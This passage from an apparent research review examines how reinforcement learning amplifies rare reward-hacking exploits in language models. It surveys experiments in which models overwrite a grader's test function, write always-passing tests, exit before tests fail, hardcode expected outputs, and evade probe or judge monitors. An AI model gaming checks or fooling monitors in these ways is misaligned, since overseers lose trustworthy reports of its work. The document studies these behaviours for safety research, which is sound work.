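In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), a model has to press colored buttons in a secret order. With one passcode, it succeeded in 60 percent of attempts at the start, and GRPO raised this to 100 percent within eight updates. With another passcode, groups of 256 attempts contained no successes, and the success rate stayed at zero. The paper notes that this doesn't show GRPO couldn't learn the second passcode after one success. Zero successes in a group of 256 is also consistent with a starting rate as high as about 1 percent, so success on the second passcode needn't have been very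 rare.

### The same rate with different results

In the movie-quotation experiment, Clay and colleagues also trained models that started at about the same rate as "copper" and got a very different result. They checked 10,000 samples before and after training with the all-or-nothing reward. The fine-tuned rows are for versions of the same models that had been fine-tuned on the quotation beforehand.

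| Model | Rate before training | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, fine-tuned | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |

The fine-tuned versions make it easier to isolate the effect of starting rate because each has the same architecture as its original model. Raising Qwen2-1.5B's starting rate from 0.31 to 7.96 percent was enough to take it from failure to near-certain success. Clay and colleagues count Qwen3-1.7B as a failure, but its rate had risen about twentyfold by the end of the run.

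"Copper" and the quotation both began at 0.31 percent, but "copper" reached 50 percent in 45 steps, while the quotation's rate barely doubled. The quotation requires 14 exact words and "copper" only one. The experiments also differ in model and training settings, so target length is only one possible cause of the difference.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved one competition mathematics problem in 3.9 percent of 128 attempts, slightly more often than Qwen2-7B produced the quotation, but training with the same kind of reward raised its success rate only to 10.2 percent. Successful solutions may reach the answer in many ways, so their shared features are harder to pick out than those of successful quotations, which all contain the same words. Exploiting one loophole in a test file might resemble producing the quotation, while an exploit that requires different code on each problem might be closer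 to solving the mathematics problem.

### A rate of 1 in 10,000

The Deusto law gives a 4 percent chance of take-off for the example run, which has 5.1 expected successes. The other rows show the predicted results for larger runs at the same starting rate.

| Expected successful groups | Rollouts at 1 in 10,000 | Chance of take-off |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 51,200 | 4% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 20 | 200,000 | 25% |
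| 36 | 356,000 | 50% |
| 79 | 790,000 | 90% |

Even odds need about 350,000 rollouts, or nearly seven times the example run. With 256 rollouts per step, this is about 1,400 steps.

The number of successes needed is the least certain part of this calculation. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) provides a third measurement. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model of ordinary size for such research, on mathematics problems, with a second language model as the judge. Some judges accepted worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, replacing 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 percent of them with each of 14 such patterns. Each run then had 300 steps of 256 rollouts, 76,800 in all.

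They counted a pattern as exploited when its share of accepted wrong answers rose by at least 5 percentage points in two tests in a row. In their core experiments, this happened in none of 112 combinations of run and pattern at the 0.3 percent dose, in 2 at 1.2 percent and in 7 at 4.0 percent. (Half of these runs used easy problems, where no pattern ever took hold, and a quarter used a judge that accepted almost none of the patterns.)

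The model that had not practiced any of the 14 patterns produced one about once in 9,200 answers. In a run against a vulnerable judge, it produced 5 such answers in 76,800 rollouts, and training did not amplify any of the patterns. This is the closest to a direct test of the 1-in-10,000 case in a pretrained language model, but it can't confirm the Deusto threshold, because five successes would be too few whether the threshold were 35 or 500.

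In the seeded runs, the exploited patterns had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded answers before exploitation began. Part of the gap with Deusto arises because Lyu and colleagues count the rewards collected during the run, including those earned after the pattern had begun to spread, whereas the Deusto study uses the starting rate throughout. Counted the same way as in the Deusto study, the weakest pattern to be exploited would have earned about 1.9 rewards per step, or roughly 580 over the whole run.

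| Study | Model | Learning rate | Expected successes at the starting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect | 1 billion parameters | 0.0001 | 20, for the rarest word, at 47.7% and rising when the run ended |
| Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues | 10.7 million parameters | 0.00003 | 35 for even odds |
| Lyu and colleagues | 1.5 billion parameters | 0.000001 | 580 for the weakest pattern exploited |

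The order matches the learning rates, as expected if smaller steps need more successes to reach the same point. But the three setups differ in so many other ways that the match only suggests this explanation. *Advanced Configurations* also describes its learning rate as that of a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that train while the model's own stay fixed, so the same learning rate in another setup might not produce the same change in behavior.

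If 580 were the right figure for a large model, a 1-in-10,000 exploit would need about 5.8 million rollouts, more than 100 times as many as in the example run. If the right figure were 20, it would need about 200,000.

The Deusto game differs from large-model training in ways that could raise or lower the threshold. Its games contain a few dozen words, and the rare action is a single choice among a few valid moves, so each success gives a fairly clean signal about what to reinforce. An exploit inside several thousand tokens of reasoning would give a much noisier signal, which should raise the number of successes needed. But switching tools in the game has only a modest advantage. After two failures, with one try left, the new tool wins 57 percent of the time and the familiar one 35 percent. On a hard programming problem, an exploit might always pass the tests while other attempts almost never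 do, so each success would reinforce the exploit more strongly.

A pretrained model may also use the component skills of an exploit in other contexts, such as opening a test file to read it, whereas the Deusto models had learned only the game. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found no effect of model size between 1.3 million and 85 million parameters, but the Llama model in the keyword runs is more than ten times larger than the largest of those models.

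## Experiments with loopholes in coding tasks

The experiments in the previous section set the starting rate by writing a rare behavior into the training text or by choosing which output to reward. In a coding task with a loophole, the starting rate depends on how often the model uses the exploit on its own, since the developer intends to reward correct programs and no example shows the exploit.

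In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained an open model on programming problems with such a loophole. Their experiment is the most useful one here because the exploit was rare at the start and they measured how rare.

### Replacing the test function

The problems come from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The grader runs the model's code and then calls a function named `run_tests()`, which holds the real tests. If the model's code defines its own function with that name, the grader calls the model's version instead. The prompt mentions the function's name but does not hint that the model can replace it.

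A program that compiles earns 0.5, and one that passes the tests earns another 3. A hack therefore earns exactly as much as a correct solution:

| What the rollout contains | Reward | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution, tests left alone | 3.5 | Correct |
| Correct solution, tests replaced | 3.5 | Correct, with an attempted hack |
| Wrong solution that passes its own replacement tests | 3.5 | Hack |
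| Wrong solution that fails its own replacement tests | 0.5 | Failed attempt |
| Wrong solution, tests left alone | 0.5 | Incorrect |

The model, Qwen3-4B, has 4 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first. Each GRPO step used 256 rollouts, 16 for each of 16 prompts. Wong and colleagues published a first version of the experiment in December 2025, with three seeds of 200 steps per setting. Each of those runs had 51,200 rollouts, as many as the example run in the earlier calculations. The 2026 paper used ten seeds of 400 steps.

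Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or attempted to hack in 0.09 percent of its responses. In the first version, all three runs learned the hack within about 80 to 100 steps. Wong and colleagues count a run as hacking once hacks outnumber correct solutions in a training step, which can happen before hacks make up half the rollouts. After training, the models hacked on about 79 percent of test attempts. In another 14 percent, they solved the problem but also replaced the tests, so about 93 percent of responses overwrote the grader. Models trained without the loophole almost never hacked.

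The test prompts used other function names, such as `verify_answer`, so the models had learned to do more than write one fixed name. Some of the models' replacement functions did nothing, some printed results without checking them, and some checked only the easy examples given in the problem. Wong and colleagues also tried two rewordings of the prompt and two other loopholes, with one run each, and hacking emerged within 200 steps in every run.

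### From 0.09 percent to takeover

At a rate of 0.09 percent, a step of 256 rollouts contains 0.23 hacks or attempts on average, so about one step in five contains at least one. If the rate had stayed constant, the run would have produced about 18 by step 80, 23 by step 100 and 46 by step 200.

These figures are upper limits on the number of rewarded hacks, because the 0.09 percent includes attempts that earned no extra reward. The rate is also uncertain because it may come from a single response. The test set had 113 problems with ten samples each, and one response in 1,130 is 0.09 percent. If the rate comes from one response, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 45,000 to 1 in 200, and the expected count by step 80 could be from 0.5 to 100.

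Taken at face value, the count agrees with the law that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues fitted to their puzzle game. Under that law, the chance of take-off is 64 percent with 46 successful groups and about 95 percent with the 92 expected over 400 steps. All ten longer runs took up the hack, which would happen a little more than half the time under the law. But the first three runs took it up by step 100, when they had sampled fewer than the 35 successes that the law requires for even odds.

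Two features of the task probably lowered the number of successes needed. Every hack defines a function with the name given in the prompt, so the successful rollouts share a clear feature even when the rest of their code differs. Before training, the model also solved the training problems in only about 20 percent of its attempts, so a hack usually earned a higher reward than most of its group.

The longer runs sampled at temperature 0.7 with a top-p of 0.95, settings that can keep a behavior from ever being sampled. All ten runs learned the hack, so top-p truncation must have left at least one way to write it. That fits an exploit that can be worded in many ways better than one that depends on a single improbable token.

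### Failed attempts before successful hacks

A high rate of attempts doesn't guarantee a high rate of successes. Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, adapted the same environment for two models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with five seeds each. In contrast to Qwen3-4B, both models replaced the tests in a large share of rollouts from the first step, but most of these attempts failed. The hack rate then went through three phases:

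- In roughly the first 10 steps, the models wrote replacement tests with real checks, which their own wrong solutions failed.
- From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly stopped replacing the tests and tried to solve the problems, with little success.
- From about step 25, they replaced the tests again, this time with functions that only printed a success message. These hacks soon dominated.

The pattern appeared in all five seeds of both models. After training, Phi-4-mini hacked on 99.9 percent of test attempts and Llama on 78.9 percent. Without access to the tests, Phi-4-mini solved only 1.2 percent of the problems and Llama only 1.9 percent.

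Wu and Tang suggest that the middle phase taught the models what kind of output passes. A simpler explanation is that the models wrote always-passing tests from the start, but at a low rate. Training would then have made the common version, which failed, less frequent and the rare version more frequent, until the rare version showed up in the totals. Wu and Tang don't report how often the models wrote always-passing tests in the first steps, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

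In this account, what matters is how often the models hacked successfully at the start, which Wu and Tang also don't report. The closest figure comes from copies of the two models trained without access to the tests. When Wu and Tang later gave them access, the copies hacked successfully on 2.5 and 1.9 percent of attempts. If the untrained models had similar rates, their starting rates were more than 20 times Qwen3-4B's, which would help explain why hacking became common so much sooner.

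### Competition from honest solutions

The growth laws predict that an exploit spreads more slowly when honest attempts often succeed. Wong and colleagues tested this with three training sets of 992 problems each. Before training, 20 percent of the model's attempts succeeded on the hard set, 38 percent on the medium set and 49 percent on the easy set. At those rates, a success has a standardized advantage of about 2 on the hard set and 1 on the easy set.

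All ten runs on the hard set learned the hack, compared with six of ten on the easy set. If difficulty made no difference, there would be only about a 4 percent chance that all four runs without hacking were in the easy set. Hacking also started an average of about 70 steps later on the easy set. Wong and colleagues then extended the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps, and the hack rate changed only slightly. So easy problems seem to have kept some runs from ever learning the hack. In the puzzle game, by contrast, most runs that had failed to learn the rare action did learn it when training continued.

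Changing the problems also changes other things, such as how often the model writes a hack. Wu and Tang ran a cleaner test that kept the problems and the grader the same. They let at most $C$ correct rollouts contribute to each update, so that training reinforced honest solutions less, and lowered $C$ from 50 to 10 in stages. In both models, successful hacking took over sooner when the cap was lower. On the same problems without a cap, Phi-4-mini had kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, while Llama, which solved fewer, had returned to it.

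This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that an exploit's growth depends on what it competes with. The cap did not itself make hacks more common or better rewarded, but it still caused them to take over earlier.

### Penalizing or removing the hacks

Wong and colleagues also tried to stop the hacking with a monitor that flags suspicious rollouts. They compared a 3-point penalty for flagged rollouts, which cancels the reward for passing, with screening, which drops flagged rollouts from the update so that their reward can't reinforce anything.

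The first monitor identified hacks perfectly because it used the real tests. In the first version of the experiment, the final hack rate stayed near zero with the penalty but rose to 0.9 percent with screening, even though screening kept every hack out of the updates. In the longer runs, hacking broke out in four of ten seeds under perfect screening.

Wong and colleagues trace this to rollouts that replaced the tests but didn't count as hacks, either because the solution was also correct or because it failed its own tests. Screening didn't remove these rollouts, and they came to make up most of those that remained.

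The formula for the sum of a feature's advantages, given at the start of the report, shows how screening can even favor replacing the tests. The perfect monitor removes a rollout with an always-passing test function if its solution is wrong and keeps it if the solution is right. Among the rollouts that remain, the always-passing function therefore appears only in successes. Suppose that in a group of 16, five rollouts write such a function and one of the five is correct, while two of the other 11 are correct. Screening removes the four hacks and leaves three successes and nine failures. The advantages then add up as follows, on a scale where a success earns 1 and a failure 0:

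- rollouts that replace the tests: $1\times0.75 = +0.75$
- rollouts that leave the tests alone: $2\times0.75-9\times0.25 = -0.75$

Rollouts that replace the tests and rollouts that don't are both correct about one time in five, so replacing the tests doesn't help the model solve problems. Training still reinforces this behavior because the monitor removes the incorrect rollouts that replaced the tests from the comparison. A penalty avoids this by keeping the hacks in the group and giving them a low reward.

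### Monitors that make mistakes

A penalty has to be large enough to make up for the hacks that the monitor misses. Wong and colleagues simulated a monitor with 90 percent accuracy by flipping a random tenth of the perfect monitor's labels. A hack then earns 0.5 when flagged and 3.5 when missed, or

$$0.9\times0.5+0.1\times3.5 = 0.8$$

on average. An honest attempt earns 0.5 for compiling plus 3 if it succeeds, but the monitor also flags a tenth of honest attempts by mistake, which costs 0.3 on average. With a success rate of $s$, the average is $0.2+3s$. Wong and colleagues put it at about 1.25, based on a success rate of 35 percent when hacking breaks out.

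That comparison favors honest attempts overall, but GRPO compares rollouts within a prompt. Setting $0.2+3s$ equal to 0.8 gives $s=0.2$, so hacking still has a higher expected reward on every problem the model solves less than 20 percent of the time. In the first version, hacking became common in one of three runs with this monitor, and the final hack rate averaged 15 percent. In that run, the monitor missed a few hacks around step 50, which pushed the average reward for hacking above the overall average. Chance played a part, because a few missed hacks have a large effect while hacks are still rare.

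Realistic monitors did worse than simulated ones of similar accuracy. Wong and colleagues tried penalties from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and from a judge, a second language model that reads the response. With either one, most runs still ended up hacking. The simulated monitor's mistakes are random, so the model can't learn to cause them. A real monitor makes the same kinds of mistakes repeatedly, so a hack written in a way the monitor tends to miss gets more reward than other hacks. Training can then amplify that way of writing, as it would any other rare behavior with a high reward.

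Wong and colleagues compared hacks from runs with a judge to hacks from runs without a monitor. With the judge, the share of hacks with explanations after the code rose from 5 to 29 percent, and the share with labeled printouts of test results rose from 5 to 21 percent. The judge was slightly more likely to miss hacks with either feature, although each correlation was weak (about −0.03).

Monitors also amplified behaviors unrelated to the loophole. In 12 of 670 runs, most of them with a monitor, the model collapsed into useless output, such as a function that returned its input unchanged. Typically, the monitor penalized most of the rollouts in a group, but a few that made no attempt at the problem were not penalized. Those few received higher rewards than the rest, and that kind of response became the usual one.

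Wu and Tang measured how strongly a model's activations pointed in a direction associated with taking shortcuts, and discounted the rewards of rollouts that scored high. This slows the growth of the exploit by shrinking its reward gap. The best version of the discount lowered the final hack rate from 99.9 to 24.9 percent for Phi-4-mini and from 78.9 to 15.1 percent for Llama.

### What changes before hacking becomes frequent

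In the runs described so far, the hack rate stayed low for dozens of steps and then rose quickly. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for changes in the model while the rate was still low. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on 3,200 problems from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming tasks. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite with three loopholes: the model could return an object that compares as equal to anything, exit the program before the tests failed, or add a configuration file that changed how the tests ran. They identified hacks with a complete test suite that did not affect the reward.

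At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked it three questions about each. Is the solution correct? Would a limited test suite accept it? Is there a way that it could pass while failing the real task? Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. The three scores rose in order, and all of them rose before hacking became frequent:

| Event | Training step |
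|---|---|
| Score for judging correctness passes its threshold | 27 |
| Score for predicting what the tests accept passes its threshold | 47 |
| Score for explaining how an exploit works passes its threshold | 103 |
| Combined score passes 0.35 | 124 |
| Hack rate reaches 25 percent at two checkpoints in a row | 164 |

The combined score, called PRIME, is the share of known hacks on which the model gets at least 4 out of 5 on all three questions. It predicted later hacking better than the current hack rate alone. Among checkpoints that hacked less than 5 percent of the time, those with a high score were hacking 37 percent of the time 20 steps later. Checkpoints that hacked 15 to 30 percent of the time but had a low score reached only 25 percent.

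That would warn developers earlier than the variance signal in Prime Intellect's keyword runs, which peaked only when the takeover was under way. But whether the exploit score rises before the hacking starts depends on what counts as hacking. In one of Beigi and colleagues' examples, the model returned an always-equal object at step 40, more than 60 steps before the score passed its threshold. So the model had probably earned rewards for some hacks well before it could reliably explain them. The score may track the early stages of amplification, but there is no evidence that it would rise before the first successful hack.

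Beigi and colleagues also switched to rewarding the model with the complete tests at step 180, when the hack rate was about 40 percent. Hacking fell to 6 percent within 20 steps and then to 3 percent, while the combined score barely moved. After 80 steps, they restored the flawed tests, and hacking returned to 25 percent in 22 steps. They compare this with the 164 steps that reaching that rate took originally and conclude that the model had kept the underlying ability. A fairer comparison would start from the point in the original run when the hack rate first reached 3 percent, because a behavior at 3 percent is already past the slow part of its growth. Either way, if a developer fixes a loophole and later reopens it by mistake, the exploit will probably return much faster than it first appeared.

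In other branches, they closed two of the three loopholes at step 180 and left one open. Whichever loophole remained, within 60 steps its exploit accounted for 85 to 91 percent of hacks and appeared in about half of all rollouts or more. A less common exploit can therefore become the main one once a developer blocks the more common ones.

After the same training, a version with 1.5 billion parameters had a hack rate of 8 percent, compared with 48 percent at 7 billion and 65 percent at 14 billion. The smallest model might have sampled fewer working exploits or been worse at learning from them. Beigi and colleagues do not state the starting hack rate, the batch size or the number of seeds, so one can't calculate how many successes any of these runs needed.

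### Larger models and more varied exploits

All the models above are small by current standards. Another team trained two much larger open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, on a mix of coding tasks. The mix included real software-repair problems from SWE-Bench and environments the team had designed to be hackable in many ways. The models received no documents or examples about the exploits.

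Both models learned to hack, and the team reports that the models found their first exploits fairly easily. GPT-OSS-120b often wrote something like "let's cheat" in its reasoning before cheating. Its exploits included overwriting test files, reading out the expected answers, and exiting before the tests could fail. Kimi more often hardcoded the expected outputs.

These environments are a harder test of amplification than one where the same function name works on every problem. Many of the exploits required the model to inspect the particular task, so successful rollouts had less in common. GPT-OSS-120b sometimes got around this by finding one exploit that worked on every task, so successes on different tasks came from the same behavior. In an environment with many tests that it couldn't overwrite, for example, it replaced the program that runs shell commands with a dummy that always reported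 success.

Kimi started out less inclined to hack than GPT-OSS-120b, and it never found an exploit in the software-repair environment SWE-Fixer. Its lower starting rate may explain this, but the team also had more trouble finding good training settings for Kimi. The runs show that large models can find varied exploits without seeding. They give little evidence of how rare those exploits were, because the team does not report starting rates for particular exploits, the step at which each took over, or the number of random seeds.

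After hacking had become common, the team also changed the prompt to tell the model never to hack and to describe hacking as a sign of a broken model. The hack rate dropped briefly and then recovered, and the models' reasoning never mentioned the instruction. As when the flawed tests returned, a behavior that training had already amplified came back quickly after a temporary drop.

### How the designs favor discovery

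The studies define hacking and its onset differently, so the steps in this table are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Rate before training | When hacking took hold | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 200-step runs | 0.09%, including failed attempts | Step 80 to 100 | 3 |
| Qwen3-4B, 400-step runs on hard problems | About the same, if the first measurement carries over | In every run | 10 |
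| Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B | Many attempts, mostly failed | Around step 25 | 5 per model |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Not stated | Step 164 | Not stated |
| GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 | Not stated, but lower for Kimi | Not stated | Not stated |

In every case, researchers built the loophole so that a model could find it. Wong and colleagues removed the training problems that Qwen3-4B always solved, and they found that hacking emerged in a reasonable number of steps only when the problem set was difficult. Their prompt also gives the name of the function to replace. The team that trained Kimi and GPT-OSS-120b ordered its tasks to encourage exploration. An environment where no model ever hacked would be little use for studying how to prevent hacking, so these experiments probably overstate how often training finds an accidental loophole of similar rarity. Ten seeds per setting is also few for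 measuring how often takeover happens. A simulator study on the same kind of task, covered later, used 325 runs.

The training runs were also short. Each of Wong and colleagues' 200-step runs took about three hours on four high-end GPUs, with 46 hacks or attempts expected per run. For an exploit that starts at 1 in 10,000 rollouts, matching that number would take about 460,000 rollouts (1,800 steps), or a little over a day on the same hardware.

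## Runs that missed the exploit or had to be seeded with it

In most of the coding runs described so far, the exploit took over. Other groups have left loopholes open and seen models train to the end without using them. Researchers often get around this by seeding, which means using fine-tuning, added documents or prompts to raise an exploit's starting rate before reinforcement learning.

Runs that missed the exploit and runs that had to be seeded with it both limit Prime Intellect's claim that no exploit is too rare for training to amplify. One of Prime Intellect's own runs missed the exploit. With a system prompt saying that the model could optimize for any scoring pattern, the 1-billion-parameter model learned to use the hidden word "silver" by step 51, but the 3-billion-parameter model had not done so when its run ended at step 100. Without a system prompt, the larger model had learned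 it in 66 steps.

### EleutherAI's 26 exploit types

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a more thorough failure, on an early version of the problem set that the group later used to test importance sampling. This version had about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The simplest exploits only required a particular string in a comment. In one of the hardest, the checker passed its inputs to the model's code and then computed the expected answers from those same inputs, so the code could change them to inputs with known answers. Each problem again had a flawed checker, a secure checker and a hint written to look like a specification, a log or an error message.

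EleutherAI mainly trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It varied the mix of exploit types and the training settings, and tried both single attempts and repeated attempts with feedback. Hacking grew very slowly, if at all. In its example run, the gap between the flawed checker's reward and the secure checker's reward grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Even that gap overstates the hacking, since the flawed checkers also passed honest programs with bugs that their tests missed. Hacking grew faster only when the prompt told the models to look for exploits, which EleutherAI considered too unlike ordinary training to be useful.

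EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't generalize a tendency to hack from one problem to another. Its evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning on 371 examples of 13 exploit types, followed by a test on the other 13 types.

| Model after fine-tuning | Exploits found when told to look | Exploits found when not told |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | About 35% | Below 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | About 35% | About 25% |

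The two models were equally able to find new exploits, but only GPT-OSS often used them unprompted.

This difference would matter a lot for rare exploits. In the `run_tests()` environment of Wong and colleagues, the same hack worked on every problem. In EleutherAI's set, each exploit worked on perhaps 1 problem in 26. Suppose the exploit for each problem appears once in 10,000 attempts. A run of 51,200 rollouts would contain 5.1 exploits on average, but only 0.2 of each type. If a success with one type strengthens hacking in general, the five successes add up, as successes seem to have done across the nine rules of the Deusto game. If it strengthens only that type, each type has to be amplified separately, from a 26th of the successes.

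The explanation is still speculative, as EleutherAI says. The fine-tuning test used Qwen models of different sizes from those EleutherAI had trained with reinforcement learning. Other results also don't fit a simple difference between model families, since Qwen3-4B learned to hack in Wong and colleagues' runs and GPT-OSS models failed to learn in a seeded experiment described below. EleutherAI planned to train GPT-OSS-20b with reinforcement learning next, but its follow-up used supervised fine-tuning instead, partly because of persistent compatibility problems in its reinforcement-learning software.

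The original post doesn't give starting rates or the number of rollouts, so it is unclear whether the runs sampled too few exploits or learned too little from each. The follow-up suggests that the rates varied widely between types of exploit. One of the two exploits that GPT-OSS-20b produced at the first checkpoint was just a magic string in the code. The types that took longest to appear were generally more complicated, such as searching the call stack for the expected answer.

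### Countdown-Code: the same models with and without seeding

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, ran a more controlled comparison on a small arithmetic game. The model must combine a few numbers, such as 6, 83, 96 and 10, to reach a target, such as 57, using each number exactly once. It receives one file with the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and another with a function that checks the answer. It returns edited versions of both, so it can solve the puzzle, replace it with an easier one, or rewrite the checking function to accept anything.

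The researchers computed a proxy reward, which is 1 if the returned test file accepts the answer, and a true reward, which is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle. Training used only the proxy reward and a basic reward for formatting. A rollout counts as a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0.

Eight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters were first trained with GRPO and no seeding. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. In both, hacking increased rapidly as the true reward stopped improving, which fits the earlier finding that progress on the intended task suppresses an exploit. The other six got better at the game instead.

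The exploit could have been present at a low rate in those six failed runs. If the stated batch size of 32 counts problems, each with eight rollouts, a run had between 120,000 and 160,000 rollouts, depending on whether the 1,000 validation problems came out of the 4,000 training problems. At a starting rate of 1 in 10,000, a run would have 12 to 16 expected successes, and the law fitted to the Deusto game gives a 13 to 19 percent chance of take-off. At 1 in 1,000, the chance would be about 99 percent. So if the law carries over to these models, the six probably started well below 1 in 1,000 but could easily have started at 1 in 10,000.

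### About 190 examples of cheating

For the seeded runs, OpenAI's o4-mini model wrote about 16,000 solutions. As in rejection sampling, Khalifa and colleagues kept those that passed the test, 15,599 in all. About 1.2 percent of these, or roughly 190, were hacks. o4-mini had not been asked to hack, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a correct answer. The researchers took the models that had not hacked, fine-tuned them on this set for five epochs, and repeated the reinforcement learning.

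| Model | Hacking without seeding | Hacking after seeding |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Did not take hold | Peaked at 80 to 90% in training, 96% in a final test |
| Qwen3-8B | Did not take hold | Rose more slowly, also peaking at 80 to 90% |
| Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B | Did not take hold | Below 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Did not take hold | Near zero |

The seeded models still almost never hacked when reinforcement learning began, and those that went on to hack started within 100 steps, about as fast as one would expect. A model that had copied the 1.2 percent rate exactly would produce about three hacks in each step of 256 rollouts and pass the Deusto threshold of 35 successful groups in about 12 steps. The seeded hacks were probably also concentrated on puzzles the model couldn't solve, where a success has the largest advantage.

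The researchers also removed the hacks from the fine-tuning set and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct again. Hacking stayed near zero for the whole run, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition they tried. The takeover therefore came from the 190 or so hacks, not from fine-tuning itself.

Seeding at 1.2 percent does not always work. It rarely worked for the answer patterns that Lyu and colleagues tested. In Countdown-Code, the same 190 examples that led Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to hack almost all the time did not have this effect on Llama-3.1-8B.

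### Does the number or the share of examples matter?

Khalifa and colleagues next fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent were hacks. All three models began hacking earlier when the set contained more hacks. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hack rate of about 80 percent with every set. With 5 percent hacks, the rate leveled off at about 19 percent in Qwen2.5-3B and about 40 percent in Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. With 10 or 20 percent, it leveled off at 45 to 52 percent in both Qwen models.

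They conclude that the share of hacks matters, whereas Souly and colleagues (2025) found that a fixed number of poisoned examples was enough whatever the size of the dataset. But this experiment can't separate the effect of share from that of number, because in a set of fixed size the two rise together. A comparison with the larger set is more informative. Llama-3.2-3B hacked less than 20 percent of the time after seeing about 190 hacks in the larger set, but 80 percent of the time after seeing only 100 in the small set. That supports the conclusion about shares, though the model also saw far fewer honest solutions in the small set and so may have been worse at the game.

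Seeding can also lower the final hack rate. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct hacked about 60 percent of the time when it discovered the exploit by itself, but only about 19 percent of the time after fine-tuning on the set with 5 percent hacks. The other 1,900 examples in that set were honest solutions, which may have taught the model to solve more puzzles and so reduced the advantage of using the exploit.

### A different exploit after seeding

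The researchers closely examined two models, which hacked in different ways. After seeding, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the checking function in practically every hack, as o4-mini had sometimes done in the fine-tuning data. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was not seeded, never edited the test file. It changed the target in every hack and also changed the numbers in about 7 percent of them.

For example, on the puzzle with a target of 57, the unseeded model tried three sums, got 29, 163 and 175, and concluded that the puzzle might contain an error. It then submitted the last sum and changed the target to 175. This differs only slightly from an honest failure, much like the accidental exploits that EleutherAI found early in its fine-tuning runs. The seeded model also failed to solve the puzzle, but it then wrote that it could override the test so that any answer would pass.

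A model that often fails at arithmetic may therefore start out changing the target fairly often and rewriting the test very rarely. Fine-tuning on o4-mini's hacks would make it rewrite the test more often. The comparison is imperfect because the two models also differ in size, and Khalifa and colleagues did not report which exploit the small model used after seeding.

The two models also responded differently to the sampling temperature in the final tests:

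| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, seeded | 96.3% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, unseeded | 60.7% | 60.0% |

At temperature 0, a model always picks its most probable token. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that seeding followed by reinforcement learning concentrated the 7-billion-parameter model's probability on one stereotyped response, and that sampling at temperature 1 sometimes produced a different one. Testing at temperature 0 can instead understate how often a model uses an exploit, which matters more when the exploit is rare. Such a test would probably find a rate of zero for an exploit that the model uses once in 10,000 attempts, or even once in 10, because the exploit is not its most probable response.

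### Seeding in Anthropic's production environments

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied hacking in coding environments that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. They did not wait for the models to discover the hacks. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe the two ways in which they supplied the knowledge:

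- In the prompted setting, the system prompt described the hacks during reinforcement learning.
- In the document setting, the model first trained on synthetic documents about the hacks, written to resemble ordinary pretraining text. Anthropic mixed these documents with real pretraining data in several proportions.

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute consider the document setting realistic because text about reward hacking could easily get into a model's pretraining data, and may already have done so. There was probably also a practical reason for using documents. By one second-hand account, Anthropic had great difficulty getting Claude to find the hacks without documents or prompts. If accurate, this is an important negative result because it comes from a large model in realistic environments, but the account doesn't include starting rates or run lengths.

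After the models had read documents describing the exploit, reinforcement learning taught them to use it. The models that learned to hack also misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging safety code. The study doesn't show how rarely a model that hadn't read the documents could sample the exploit and still learn to use it.

### The replication with open models

Golechha and colleagues repeated both settings with four open models: a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, a 32-billion-parameter Olmo, GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-OSS-120b. They removed the easy problems from CodeContests and trained on the rest with DAPO, using the same three loopholes as Beigi and colleagues.

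In the prompted setting, the system prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them. All four models learned to hack anyway under most settings of the KL penalty. Detailed English descriptions led to hacking more consistently than other styles of hint. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo, hacking appeared sooner with a weaker penalty.

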